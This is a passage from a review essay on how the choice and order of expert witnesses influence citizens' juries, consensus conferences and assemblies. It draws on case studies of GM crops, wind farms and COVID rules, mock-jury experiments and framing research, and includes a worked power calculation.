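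At least half of the wind farm witnesses thought the juries should have heard from residents with personal experience of a wind farm. Others said that such speakers were not qualified and would only repeat the academic literature without a scientist's judgment. But residents would be invited to describe what living near a wind farm is like, which the literature may not cover. The risk is that one vivid account could influence jurors more than a survey of a thousand households, since Roberts and Lightbody found the Scottish jurors very responsive to anecdotes and moving stories.

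### The French conference of 1998

The list of experts offered to the French panel came from the parliamentary inquiry into GM crops, led by Jean-Yves Le Déaut. More than 200 people gave evidence to the inquiry in about six months, so the list could have been broad. But an inquiry run by supporters of the technology would probably have looked for different people than one run by its critics.

Marris and Joly show that the organisers expected the teachers at the preparatory weekends to be neutral, and treated scientists from universities and public research institutes as neutral because they worked for the state. People with known interests could speak only at the public conference, after the panel had written its questions. Environmental groups objected that most of the teachers and organisers favoured GM crops or were helping to develop them, and wanted the panel to hear rival accounts from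 the start. Le Déaut at first planned to keep the teachers' names secret to protect them from pressure, which made the groups more suspicious.

The panel at the public conference questioned 27 experts, a more varied group than these objections might suggest. They included representatives of Monsanto, Novartis, two French biotechnology firms and the food companies Danone and Nestlé. Several scientists, the Green party and a left-wing farmers' union urged the panel to call for a moratorium. The panel accepted GM crops subject to conditions, and some members wanted a moratorium until the conditions were met. Marris and Joly think the speakers probably encouraged this position, since such panels rarely recommend a moratorium.

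The public scientists who took part argued that state-funded research was a safeguard against commercial interests, and the panel also echoed this in its recommendations, asking for more such research to "guarantee its independence" from the private sector. But it remained unconvinced by the companies' argument that GM crops were needed to feed the world, and noted a gap between the companies' public relations and reality.

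The conference did not dwell on patents, which were central to the dispute in many other countries, and the report makes no recommendation on them. A different list of experts might have changed that, but the omission could also be because patents entered the French public debate only that summer.

### Nineteen experts in Denmark

In May 2003 the Danish Board of Technology held a consensus conference on environmental economics, which puts prices on things such as clean air so that governments can compare the costs and benefits of protecting them. The panel was judging a profession as much as a technology, so the choice of experts mattered more than usual. For *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) attended the conference and studied its documents.

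A planning committee drew up a list of candidates, and the panel chose among them. Of the 19 experts who spoke, nine were economists, four natural scientists and three political scientists. The others were a sociologist, a member of the national ethics council and a representative of a conservation organisation. The experts came from a wide range of disciplines, but none called themselves an ecological economist. Ecological economics is the main rival school within economics, the discipline the panel was judging. It sees the economy as part of a limited natural world and doubts that prices can capture everything in that world. Blok finds the absence curious, because Denmark had several ecological economists, one of them internationally known.

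The panel accepted environmental economics as a practical tool under certain conditions and summed up its view as "money isn't everything". Blok traces much of the criticism in the panel's report to two speakers. One, a well-known natural scientist, spoke about risks that nobody has thought of yet and argued for precaution, which the report then stressed. The other, a sociologist with experience of the surveys that economists use to put a price on nature, objected that these surveys treat people as consumers rather than citizens. Some of her points reappeared "almost word-for-word" in the report.

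She also proposed a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the percentage by which economists reduce future costs and benefits for each year until they occur. At 3%, harm worth £100 a century from now counts as about £5 today, while at zero it counts as the full £100. The economists argued about her proposal in front of the panel, which then reported that they seemed to disagree among themselves. Blok thought the conservation organisation's warning against turning nature into a commodity was easy to dismiss as vague. The sociologist was more persuasive because she could challenge the economists on their own methods. Blok advises organisers to look for experts who combine technical and ethical knowledge.

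Because the list included only one sociologist, a scheduling conflict could have kept these points out of the hearing. The verdict might still have been the same, since the panel may already have felt that some things have no price and found in her talk a good way to say so. Blok could not observe the panel's private discussions, and he accepts that nobody knows how it would have judged with other experts. Nor is this known for the French, Swiss and Scottish panels, because none of the researchers who studied them varied the witness list.

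### What the witnesses said afterwards

Roberts and colleagues interviewed all seven wind farm witnesses about six months after the juries, and five of them again in the winter of 2015. Not all the witnesses seem to have understood their role as the organisers did. The organisers had asked them to help jurors get to grips with the topic, but at least three thought they were there to educate the jurors, and one called experts "custodians of knowledge". Four doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time, and one said the material had to be dumbed down.

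The witnesses trusted their own evidence and doubted everyone else's, especially their opponents'. All the witnesses in favour of wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or trade body, and other witnesses dismissed them as an "industry mouthpiece". Some witnesses from outside universities saw academics as "loose cannons" who answered to nobody for what they said. Several did not seem to recognise that they might be biased too. These complaints are poor evidence of who was right, because they came from seven rivals on a disputed subject. They do suggest that every witness on a list can think it unfair even when the organisers think it is balanced.

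Several witnesses were surprised by how demanding and adversarial the questioning was, even though they had been briefed. Most said they would probably not do it again, whereas 97% of the jurors were willing to serve on another jury. Only two witnesses believed that future juries might influence political decisions. If this is typical, organisers will find it harder each time to recruit witnesses, and those who return will tend to have the strongest reasons for wanting to be heard.

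### What organisers publish about selection

Roberts, Salamon and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, read the public reports of 23 citizens' assemblies, panels and juries on climate change held in the United Kingdom since 2019, which had 476 witnesses in total. All 23 reports gave some details of the members' age, gender, income and ethnicity, but none gave any of these details for the witnesses. Most reports named the body that chose the witnesses, usually an oversight panel, but did not explain its criteria. Four did not say how the witnesses were chosen. The researchers looked only at published material, so the organisers may have taken more care than they described.

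Of the 476 witnesses, 45 spoke to more than one panel, and three, all academics, spoke to five or six. Roberts and her colleagues reasonably conclude that the panels were not simply hearing the same people. But counting people understates how much the witness lists overlapped, because those 45 made at least 99 of some 530 appearances, or nearly a fifth. If a few researchers favour a particular policy, their views could reach many panels that appear independent.

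Twenty of the 23 panels paid their members, usually between £100 and £300, but no report mentions paying witnesses or providing childcare for them, even though most sessions took place in the evenings and at weekends. Someone speaking for a small charity might have had to give up a free day to appear alongside a person whose employer counted the day as work.

Scotland's Climate Assembly gave the clearest account of how it chose its topics and the positions it wanted to hear. Its Evidence Group, made up of experts, identified the witnesses, influenced the assembly's design, gave evidence and commented on the draft recommendations. Even here, the published material does not explain how the group's members were selected or who had the final say over the witnesses.

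## Experiments that vary the experts or their order

To measure the effect of witness selection, a researcher has to give different witnesses to comparable panels. Leino and colleagues (2022) came close to this in Finland in *Expert hearings in mini-publics*. They convened two groups of 35 people to judge the government's COVID-19 restrictions and had them question the same four experts in opposite orders.

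### Four experts in two orders

The researchers sent postcards to 6,000 randomly chosen residents, offering €75 for a weekend of online discussion. Of the 261 people who answered the first survey, 70 stayed for both days, 13 and 14 March 2021. Of those 70, 64% had a high level of education, compared with 23% of Finns. The event was held for research and did not feed into any government decision.

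One pair of experts was a professor of public law and a sociologist who studied the pandemic's effects on inequality and mental health. The other was an epidemiologist and a doctor in charge of a city's pandemic response. Group A questioned the legal and social experts on Saturday and the health experts on Sunday, and group B did the reverse. Nobody gave a lecture or handed out briefing materials. Each day the participants wrote questions in small groups of six to eight, put them to the two experts in a plenary session, discussed the answers and filled in a survey.

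Leino and colleagues expected the health experts to make people more favourable to restrictions and the legal and social experts to make them more critical. They also expected whichever pair spoke first to have the stronger effect, because it would frame the issue for the rest of the weekend. The two pairs did describe the issue differently. The legal and social experts stressed basic rights and the way restrictions had deepened inequality, while the health experts worried about people ignoring the rules.

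In the surveys, the researchers asked participants whether containment should rest on clear orders instead of recommendations. They also asked how acceptable participants found five kinds of restriction, such as school closures, and added up the ratings into a 50-point index.

| Average opinion | Start | After Saturday | After Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders over recommendations (1 to 5), group A | 3.91 | 4.02 | 4.05 |
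| Orders over recommendations (1 to 5), group B | 3.43 | 3.89 | 3.26 |
| Support for restrictions (0 to 50), group A | 37.45 | 39.85 | 40.19 |
| Support for restrictions (0 to 50), group B | 35.03 | 36.77 | 37.43 |

Group B moved towards strict orders after hearing the health experts and moved back, slightly past its starting point, after hearing the legal and social experts the next day. Both shifts were statistically significant. On the index, the two groups changed by similar amounts, with no significant difference between them on either day. On Saturday, support rose by 0.66 points more in group A than in group B, although group A had just heard the more critical pair. On Sunday, it rose by 0.31 points more in group B. Leino and colleagues conclude that neither the experts' field nor their order had a systematic effect, and suggest that this may be because participants wrote the questions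 themselves.

The swing in group B is weaker evidence of expert influence than it looks, because the same experts barely moved group A. Group B scored lower on a knowledge test at the start and learned more over the weekend, so its members may have had less settled opinions. Leino and colleagues do not say that they assigned people to the groups at random. They also tested each group's change against zero, not against the other group's change. Based on the two groups' combined standard errors, the difference between their shifts is well within the range of chance on Saturday and just outside it on Sunday. The Sunday difference is weak evidence, because the researchers asked several questions.

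Order did seem to affect how participants rated the experts. Both groups gave Sunday's pair higher marks than Saturday's for all six qualities on the form, including usefulness and depth. The average mark for being convincing rose from 3.52 to 3.94 out of 5. Participants may have become better at asking questions, and Sunday's experts had practised on the other group the day before.

### What the Finnish experiment could not test

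By Sunday evening everyone had heard all four experts, so the final survey shows only whether the order mattered. It doesn't show what happens when an organiser leaves one side off the list of experts. The Saturday survey comes closer to testing this, since each group had heard only one pair by then. But participants knew from the schedule that two more experts were coming, so some may have held back their judgment.

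The experts were also moderate. All of them thought Finland had done fairly well compared with other countries. The law professor had advised on the pandemic legislation, and the doctor had helped to carry it out. A panel on a disputed technology might hear more opposed views, such as those of a company that wants to sell it and a campaigner who wants it banned.

Finally, the participants had lived under the restrictions, on and off, for a year, so they had opinions and experience to weigh against what an expert told them. Members of a panel on a new technology, like most of the Oxfordshire group, usually know little about it, so they are much less able to resist a one-sided list of experts.

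### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

A nonsignificant result can mean that there was no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The calculation below estimates the smallest difference that the Finnish experiment had an 80% chance of detecting between the two groups' changes on the 50-point index.

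The standard deviation of 11.46, which measures how widely people's scores were spread at the start, comes from the article, as does the figure of 35 people per group. Three other inputs are assumptions:

- Each person's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8.
- Every small group had exactly seven members.
- Changes within a small group have a correlation of 0.05, because its members talked to each other.

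The test is the usual two-sided one at the 5% level.

1. People who start with high scores tend to end with high scores, so changes vary less than the scores themselves. The standard deviation of a change is 11.46 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 7.25 points.
2. If all the participants were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' average changes would be 7.25 × √(1/35 + 1/35), or about 1.73 points.
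3. Similarity within small groups multiplies the variance by 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.3. The standard error therefore grows by √1.3, to about 1.98 points.
4. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the power). That gives 2.8 × 1.98, or about 5.5 points.

The first assumption fits the published standard errors, which imply a correlation of roughly 0.74 between the first and second surveys and 0.83 between the first and last. The within-group correlation is a guess, and doubling it to 0.1 raises the answer to about 6.1 points. The multiplier of 2.8 is also a little low for an experiment with only ten small groups. A multiplier of about 3.2 would give 6.3 points.

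Support for restrictions among all 70 participants rose by 2.57 points over the weekend, and the experiment could reliably detect only an order effect more than twice that size. If the order had made a difference of 2.57 points, the researchers would have had about a one in four chance of detecting it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 points, they would have needed about 25 small groups in each arm, or 350 people.

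Given the combined standard errors for the two groups, the Saturday results are compatible with the health experts raising support by anywhere from about 4.5 points less to about 3 points more than the legal and social experts did. This range rules out a very large effect on this index but not a moderate one in either direction.

All five small groups in each arm sat in the same plenary session, so one memorable answer could have influenced 35 people at once. In that respect the experiment had only one panel per arm, and adding small groups would not change that. A better version would repeat the hearings several times with each order.

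### Why comparing countries does not help

Witness lists differ much more between countries than between the two halves of the Finnish event. But comparing a French panel with a Danish one, for example, would not isolate the effect of the list, because whatever shapes a country's list also shapes its panel members. Where campaigners have argued about a technology in public for ten years, organisers know more critics to invite, and members have already heard many of the critics' arguments.

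Suppose a panel in one country hears four critics of a GM crop among its 12 experts, and opposition among its members rises from 25% to 30%. In another country, a panel hears eight critics, and opposition rises from 55% to 60%. Each panel moved by five points, so the four extra critics may have made no difference, even though the second panel ended up 30 points more opposed than the first.

Subtracting the starting opinions is still not enough, because opinions also change among people who don't attend a panel. While the Finnish panel was meeting, Leino and colleagues surveyed 131 people who were not part of it. Their average support for restrictions was 38.91, compared with 36.14 among people who had answered the recruitment survey, begun in February, but did not take part. That gap of about 2.8 points is as large as the rise among the participants, which the researchers think was probably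 due in part to the worsening epidemic. The figure is rough because the samples are small and made up of different people. Both halves of the Finnish panel lived through the same news, so its effect cancels out when they are compared, which is not the case for panels in two countries.

Adding more countries would not solve the problem either if each country still had its own list. A researcher would need at least two panels with different lists in each country, to compare panels within countries before comparing countries.

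### Experiments since 2023

No experiment published between 2023 and 2026 appears to have compared panels that judged a new technology after hearing from both sides with panels that heard from only one. Several recent studies vary related factors.

The closest experiment is by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, which ran 36 workshops on AI in public services with 280 people in 2025. Half of the workshops included a Q&A with an independent AI expert, according to Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered*. All participants watched nine short animated videos that outsiders had checked for balance. Attitudes to public-sector AI became more favourable by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale, with no meaningful difference between the workshops with and without the expert.

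Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* detected no effect from removing a neutral expert, which counts against the idea that people change their minds mainly when they question experts directly. However, Nesta had researched what participants were likely to ask, and the videos already answered many of those questions. The videos were also balanced and stayed in place when the expert was removed, so no group heard only one side. Half the workshops were online and half in person, and people reported enjoying the in-person ones slightly more. The study could therefore detect a modest difference in enjoyment, but Nesta accepts that it may have been too small to detect an effect of the expert.

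Nesta also did not test whether the expert changed people's views of the particular AI tool they considered, which are the verdicts a sponsor would care about most. It compared only general attitudes, such as trust in public-sector AI, with and without the expert. Each workshop considered one of two tools. In Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, 60% felt positive about a tool that sorts the public's replies to government consultations. In Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, 83% of the general public felt positive about a tool that writes up social workers' meetings.

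Other researchers have changed the source of information or the way the panel meets. Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby (2026), in *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action*, compared a single panel that had an AI assistant with local knowledge to a single panel that did not. The two met a week apart in Kirklees, in northern England, in April 2026. Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, in *The Experts the People Want*, tested whether the public trusts expert information more after reading that members of the 2025 Dutch climate assembly had chosen the experts themselves. The study did not test the effect on the assembly's verdict. Mathys (2023), in the thesis *Breaking with consensus frames*, analysed how experts framed their talks to a Swiss assembly on food policy and found that they used "sustainability" so loosely that it left much room for interpretation. The thesis had no second assembly with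 other speakers for comparison.

Cost does not fully explain the gap. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly allocated 671 Finns to discuss in person, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated one, nearly twice as many people as the power calculation requires. Ethics may be a bigger obstacle, since researchers would have to give some people a one-sided account of a public issue. In an event held purely for research, they could present the missing side after the final vote and explain what they had done.

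### Trials with one expert and with two

Jury researchers have run this kind of experiment many times, because they can show hundreds of people the same staged trial and change one witness. Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024), in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, tested testimony that links a bullet to a particular gun. When only the prosecution called an expert, most participants thought that testimony was enough to convict. When the defence called its own expert, guilty verdicts fell significantly and participants saw firearms examination in general as less reliable.

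What an opposing expert says also matters. In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) gave 1,716 adults a mock trial in which a prosecution expert matched the defendant to a fingerprint. Some heard a defence expert explain that such comparisons can go wrong. Others heard a defence expert who had examined the print and either found it unsuitable for comparison or concluded that it was not the defendant's. All three kinds of testimony changed participants' views of the prosecution's evidence, but the two based on examining the print had more effect than the one about errors in general. This suggests that an opposing expert with their own data would sway a technology panel more than one who only warns about uncertainty.

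Jurors also respond to how an expert came to testify. In American courts, each side usually picks and pays its own experts. With a blinded expert, an intermediary selects and pays the expert to review the case without revealing which side asked. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. In some versions, one of the two was blinded. With two ordinary experts, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them. From a 46% baseline, that means about 63% would find negligence when the patient had the blinded expert, and about 30% when the doctor did.

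Robertson and Yokum also cite a comparison of radiologists who read X-rays in asbestos lawsuits, which shows why jurors might care how experts are chosen. Radiologists hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities in 95.9% of cases, while a panel of supposedly independent reviewers found them in 4.5%. Defence lawyers commissioned the comparison, so the true gap may be smaller. But a jury that heard only one group would get a very different picture of the same X-rays from a jury that heard only the other.

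Most of these jurors decided alone, but the chapter *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) reports on juries that deliberated about a civil case. Jurors found blinded experts more credible, but other facts of the case and the jurors' own cultural values also weighed heavily in the discussion. In a separate criminal case without deliberation, a blinded expert called by the defence made acquittal more likely, but blinding did not similarly help the prosecution.

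People can hear experts on both sides and still fail to recognise the better evidence. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, put 192 students into 32 juries of six to decide whether chemicals at work had given a man cancer. One expert relied on a sound study of rats and the other on a flawed one with no control group. For half the juries, a lawyer's cross-examination exposed the flaws, while for the other half it covered only matters such as the experts' credentials and fees. Before discussion, jurors who had not heard about the flaws rated the weaker expert slightly more credible than the stronger one.

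After discussion, juries in which the flaws had been exposed rated the stronger expert 1.55 points more credible than the weaker one on a six-point scale, compared with 0.40 points in the other juries. Salerno and colleagues conclude that discussion made individual jurors more accurate only where the flaws had been exposed. In the other juries, people who do not enjoy thinking hard tended to become less accurate, while those who do showed no significant change. These accuracy findings depend on the statistical model, because average accuracy rose by about the same amount in both conditions. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the sound study supported.

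An expert's manner can also weaken the effect of good evidence. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* reports an experiment in which mock jurors treated an arrogant expert with strong evidence much like a pleasant one with weak evidence. Pleasant experts were no more persuasive than a plain transcript, but unpleasant ones were less persuasive. An organiser could therefore weaken the opposing side by choosing a capable but abrasive expert to represent it.

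### From the courtroom to a technology panel

These experiments are the best evidence that leaving out one side's expert can change a verdict, but a trial differs from a technology panel in ways that affect the size of the change.

Jurors decide what happened, and one decisive fact, such as whose fingerprint was on the glass, can settle it. A panel on gene-edited salmon also has to decide whose gains and risks matter more, so its members may rely more on their own values, as the deliberating mock juries partly did. But panel members usually have no rule for what to do when in doubt. Criminal jurors must acquit unless the prosecution has proved its case, so a defence expert only has to raise doubt. A critic speaking to a technology panel may have to do more, particularly if the organisers have asked for evidence of harm, as they did in the German assessment of weedkiller-resistant crops.

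Real panels also have more chances to notice that an expert is missing. Their members meet for days, ask questions, and in some formats request witnesses, while most mock jurors watch a recording or read a transcript and give a verdict without being able to ask anything. An expert's absence therefore probably has a larger effect in the experiments than it would on a panel. However, in a real trial each side has a lawyer whose job is to find the missing expert and challenge the other side's. A technology panel normally has no such person, so if the organisers leave a side out, the panel members have to notice the gap themselves.

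## Whether questioning and discussion correct one-sided information

Much of the case for lay panels rests on the possibility that members will notice gaps in the evidence without a lawyer's help. Unlike a newspaper reader, a panel member can ask a witness what the talk left out, ask the next witness whether it was true, and compare notes with a dozen people of different ages, jobs and politics. Members also have to give one another reasons, so others are likely to challenge a view that rests on a slogan. If this works, an organiser who slants the briefing gains only a temporary advantage, because questioning and discussion correct the slant before the verdict.

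Panel members sometimes challenge what they are told. The French members interrupted their teachers, and a farmer in Andhra Pradesh answered a claim about food shortages by pointing to the surplus he could not sell. Leino and colleagues also suggested that the order of experts made no difference in Finland because participants wrote the questions. But none of these cases shows that questioning or discussion removed a slant. To show that, a researcher has to give people slanted information and measure its effect before and after they discuss it.

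### Conversations after a slanted article

Druckman and Nelson (2003) ran an experiment, reported in *Framing and Deliberation*, with 261 participants on a proposal to limit the money in American election campaigns. Some read an article that treated the limits as a matter of free speech, since giving money is a way of supporting a cause. Others read an article that treated them as a matter of special interests buying influence. Readers of the special interests article should be more favourable to the limits, and the difference in support between the two groups measures the framing effect.

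The researchers randomly assigned people to seven groups. Six groups each read one of the two articles and had one of three kinds of conversation, and the seventh read neither article.

| Conversation after reading | Conditions | Did the article still affect opinions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (one per article) | Yes |
| With people who had read the same article | 2 | Yes |
| With a group that included readers of both articles | 2 | No |

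Discussion removed the framing effect in groups that mixed readers of the two articles, but did not reduce it in groups where everyone had read the same one. Both kinds of group had similar participants with the same chance to think aloud, object and change their minds, but only the mixed groups let participants hear from someone who had read the other article. When the researchers had not supplied a rival account, participants did not come up with one strong enough to reduce the effect.

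A small framing effect could have remained after the mixed conversations without being detected. If the seven conditions were about equal in size, each had some 37 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/37)), and the chance is lower here because the responses of people who talk to each other are not independent.

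Druckman and Nelson questioned participants again about ten days later and found that the framing effects had faded. This is more reassuring about newspaper articles than about panels, which report at the end of the event. If a slanted briefing affects members for a week, the ministry will have their verdict before the effect wears off.

Druckman and Nelson found that discussion left the effect about the same in groups that had read the same article, rather than making like-minded people more extreme, as is commonly feared. *Deliberative Distortions*, an analysis of small groups in 21 deliberative polls, likewise reports no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more uniform or more extreme, or to drift towards the views of their better-off members. But deliberative polls supply balanced materials, and the paper's definition of deliberation requires arguments that are "not all on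 one side", so its results do not extend to a panel with a lopsided briefing.

### When two accounts compete

*Political Preference Formation* (Druckman, 2004) examines another kind of frame, in which two wordings describe the same outcomes. In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1981 to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people given this wording, 72% chose A. Others read that 400 people would die under A, and that B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose A.

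Druckman tested how the wording of a problem affects people's decisions. When people read one wording and decided alone, the usual large effect appeared. The effect shrank or disappeared when people also read the opposite wording, or discussed the problem in a group whose members had read different versions. Discussion reduced the effect less in groups whose members had all read the same wording.

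A participant in the disease problem can see through the wording by subtracting 200 from 600, so a conversation partner only has to prompt the subtraction. Members of a technology panel, however, cannot work out from a briefing what it omits. If a leaflet mentions 5,000 heated homes but leaves out a 25-year contract to supply waste, they cannot discover the contract by thinking about the leaflet.

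Hearing both sides does not always produce a fair contest, either. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested arguments for and against a plan to control a city's growth and, in a second experiment, arguments about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. A separate group first rated the strength of each argument. They rated preserving open space as a strong reason for the growth plan, its economic cost as a strong reason against it, and voters' lack of competence to decide such matters as a weak reason against it. Participants then read different mixtures, in which one side's arguments might be stronger or appear more often.

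Chong and Druckman found that a strong case beat a weak one even when people encountered the weak one more often. A weak case could also backfire by pushing people further towards the other side. When both sides had a strong case, the two largely offset each other and opinions stayed moderate. Chong and Druckman conclude that competition changes the influence of framing but does not eliminate it.

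A panel can hear equal numbers of experts for and against a technology and still get a one-sided briefing. An organiser who invites a company's best engineer and a critic with a poor argument may help the company more than by inviting no critic at all. This can happen unintentionally, because critics who are short of time and money may be less prepared. Discussion could help if members improved the weak case by asking what a better critic would say, but Chong and Druckman's participants read alone, so their experiments cannot show whether groups do this.

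### What members can bring with them

These experiments suggest that when every member of a panel has had the same briefing and heard the same experts, the group can correct a slant only with what its members already know or can learn by questioning the witnesses. That may be a lot on a familiar subject, but it is usually little on a new technology, as it was in Oxfordshire. This is an inference, since no experiment appears to have tested it on whole panels.

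The chance that a panel will correct an omission falls quickly as fewer people know the missing fact. This can be roughly calculated. If a briefing leaves out one important fact that a share *p* of the population knows, a panel of *n* people drawn at random includes at least one person who knows it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of the public who know the fact | Panel of 15 | Panel of 150 |
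|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 14% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 14% |

The 10% row might describe knowledge of a local bus service, and the last row knowledge of how carbon dioxide behaves in porous rock. Larger panels are more likely to include someone who knows, but their members talk in small groups, so that person may inform only one group.

A panel member who knows a fact missing from the briefing also has to mention it, and groups are bad at bringing out what only one member knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of four students information about three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided it so that each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, few groups did, although the group as a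 whole still had everything. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this design in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information, partly because members spent far more time on what they all already knew, which on a lay panel would include the briefing.

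Members may also drop a disagreement before it becomes useful. Adams, a political scientist at San Diego State University, examined eight National Issues Forums, American public discussions built around an issue guide. When participants disagreed, they often said little in reply to each other and soon moved to another topic. They rarely pursued a disagreement, and when they did, the conversation was often unclear and incoherent. People in Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups evidently exchanged enough views for the effect to vanish, but they had one narrow subject and had just read about it. A panel with six themes and a report to write may not spend long enough on any one theme.

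Practice at deliberating may help. In the student forums that Kadlec and colleagues ran, students with more experience of deliberation were better at turning an issue presented as a fight between two sides into a shared problem. There were too few forums to rule out chance, though, and most panel members are new to deliberation because organisers recruit ordinary people.

Barisione's distinction between counterarguments and counterframes helps show which gaps in a briefing a lay panel might fill. For example, a briefing might present robots that help old people wash and dress as an answer to a shortage of care workers. One counterargument is that the robots will need so much maintenance that they save no labour, but a panel member would need repair records or an engineer's help to make that case well. A counterframe would be that the care worker's visit is the only conversation some people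 have all day. Anyone with an elderly parent could raise this, and it would change what the panel is discussing.

Lay members may therefore be better at noticing a missing frame than a missing fact. The Oxfordshire group, for example, turned a sentence about a price guarantee into a question of who profits at the public's expense, and some participants in *GM Nation?* kept comparing the crops with Iraq. But both groups took the rival frame from a public dispute they had already followed. People have less to draw on when a technology resembles nothing in the news or has no obvious place in daily life. A counterframe without facts is also easy for an expert to dismiss, as Blok thought the conservation organisation's warning was in Denmark.

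### How the Scottish jurors used evidence

The Scottish wind farm juries show this difference within one event. Researchers read the transcripts of the second Saturday, when the jurors in each town split into two groups to draft their principles, and found that jurors handled evidence on health and the environment quite differently from evidence on money.

Jurors closely questioned the experts' financial figures. A group in Helensburgh wanted to know what the wind farm's developer had paid for the land and where the money came from. It proposed an itemised electricity bill so that households could see what wind power cost and saved them. A group in Aberfeldy thought that tourism might suffer and that a landowner should not profit when everybody lost the view. Some jurors distrusted the statistics altogether, and one blamed "creative accountants", although an organiser had assured the group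 that the figures had sources.

Jurors also drew on their own experience to assess the technology. One in Coldstream pointed out how much computers had changed in 25 years, the period under discussion, and the group concluded that past evidence on turbine efficiency might not hold.

On health and the environment, jurors mostly deferred to experts or wished for better ones. Jurors in all three towns asked for clear and unbiased information but did not discuss what would make it unbiased. One Aberfeldy group tried to decide whether wind farms make people living nearby ill, but concluded only that this was "not proven", borrowing the third verdict then available in Scottish criminal trials.

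The jurors heard one-sided evidence on health and wildlife. In both adversarial sessions, opponents of wind farms described harm to both, while supporters spoke about jobs, community funds and climate change and offered no evidence on local harm. The jurors' handbook had some material on noise and health but nothing on environmental effects. The jurors could have filled the gap with questions, but they asked mainly about technical points, social and economic matters and how the authorities make planning decisions, and comparatively little about health and the environment. People seem to ask about what interests them or what they half understand, which may not be where the evidence is thin.

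The jurors did, however, question what the opponents told them. When one Aberfeldy juror repeated an anti-wind witness's description of the issue, the rest of the group criticised and rejected it. The same group's "not proven" verdict is also a sensible response to an accusation that nobody has answered. Discussion gave the jurors a reason to withhold judgment, but it could not supply the missing evidence.

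The researchers offer several explanations for the contrast. Health and the environment had received less attention on the first Saturday, the supporters may have seemed to have a business interest, and jurors may have felt more confident where they had experience. The inference about prior knowledge predicts the last of these, but the transcripts are not enough to distinguish it from the others. The analysis also depends on the researchers' reading of the arguments, and does not measure whether any juror's opinion moved closer to what fuller evidence would have supported.

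A study of the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 measured the experts' influence on a larger scale. Researchers used automatic transcription to produce more than 380,000 words of text from the sessions, then estimated how much of each expert's talk, question session and other item went to each topic. The topics experts spoke about shaped the later discussions but did not dominate them, under several measures. Members also reacted less strongly to testimony from women, so who presents a point may affect how much discussion it gets. Topic counts cannot be used to tell which side members took, and members may have discussed an expert's subject in order to disagree. But framing works by determining what people discuss, so the finding is only partly reassuring.

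### Panels more cautious than their governments

Lay panels on GM food mostly disagreed with the governments and research councils that pay for such panels, which suggests that organisers cannot easily steer them. *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues, 2009) examined panels in France, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland, using consensus conferences where possible. Although the events came about in very different ways, the panels almost always took a more precautionary view than the people in power. Dryzek and colleagues call the elites' outlook "Promethean", meaning that they are confident in what technology can do.

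This is the best evidence that lay panels resist their sponsors' influence, because it covers six countries and the pattern is contrary to the sponsors' usual interests. A method that returned the sponsor's opinion probably would not produce this pattern. The researchers think the difference has structural causes. One likely cause is that ministers are responsible for growth and investment, while panel members eat the food themselves.

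Measuring a briefing's influence, however, requires comparing panels that received different briefings, rather than comparing panels with elites. Suppose 70% of a panel would oppose a GM crop after a fair briefing, but 55% do after a briefing that favours it. If only 20% of ministers are opposed, the panel looks defiant even though the briefing has reduced opposition by 15 points. Members who began more wary than ministers could stay that way under almost any programme.

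The panels also heard from critics. Greenpeace spoke in London in 1994, and the French panel heard the Green party and a farmers' union call for a moratorium. The panels' caution may reflect what these critics said, in which case there was no one-sided list of speakers to overcome. The format may also encourage caution, since a group that has to agree on a text overnight can usually agree to attach conditions.

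Dryzek and colleagues argue that if panels regularly disagree with elites and policy hardly changes, it is unclear why elites pay for panels or how panels can make a policy legitimate. They think panels could work where elites become less Promethean, and give Denmark as an example because its politics had absorbed the idea that a cleaner economy can also be a richer one. A sponsor who expects a panel to be cautious has some reason to choose a narrow question, as the British research council did when it preferred crops to animals.

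### Conditions that strengthen expert influence

The widest survey of the evidence is Newig's 2026 conference paper *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies*, a systematic review of 92 empirical studies of citizens' assemblies and similar panels. Newig finds substantial evidence that experts influence both the discussions and the recommendations. He does not consider this a fault in itself, since members are there to learn. In his account, whether the influence becomes undue depends on how organisers design the event and on the politics around it.

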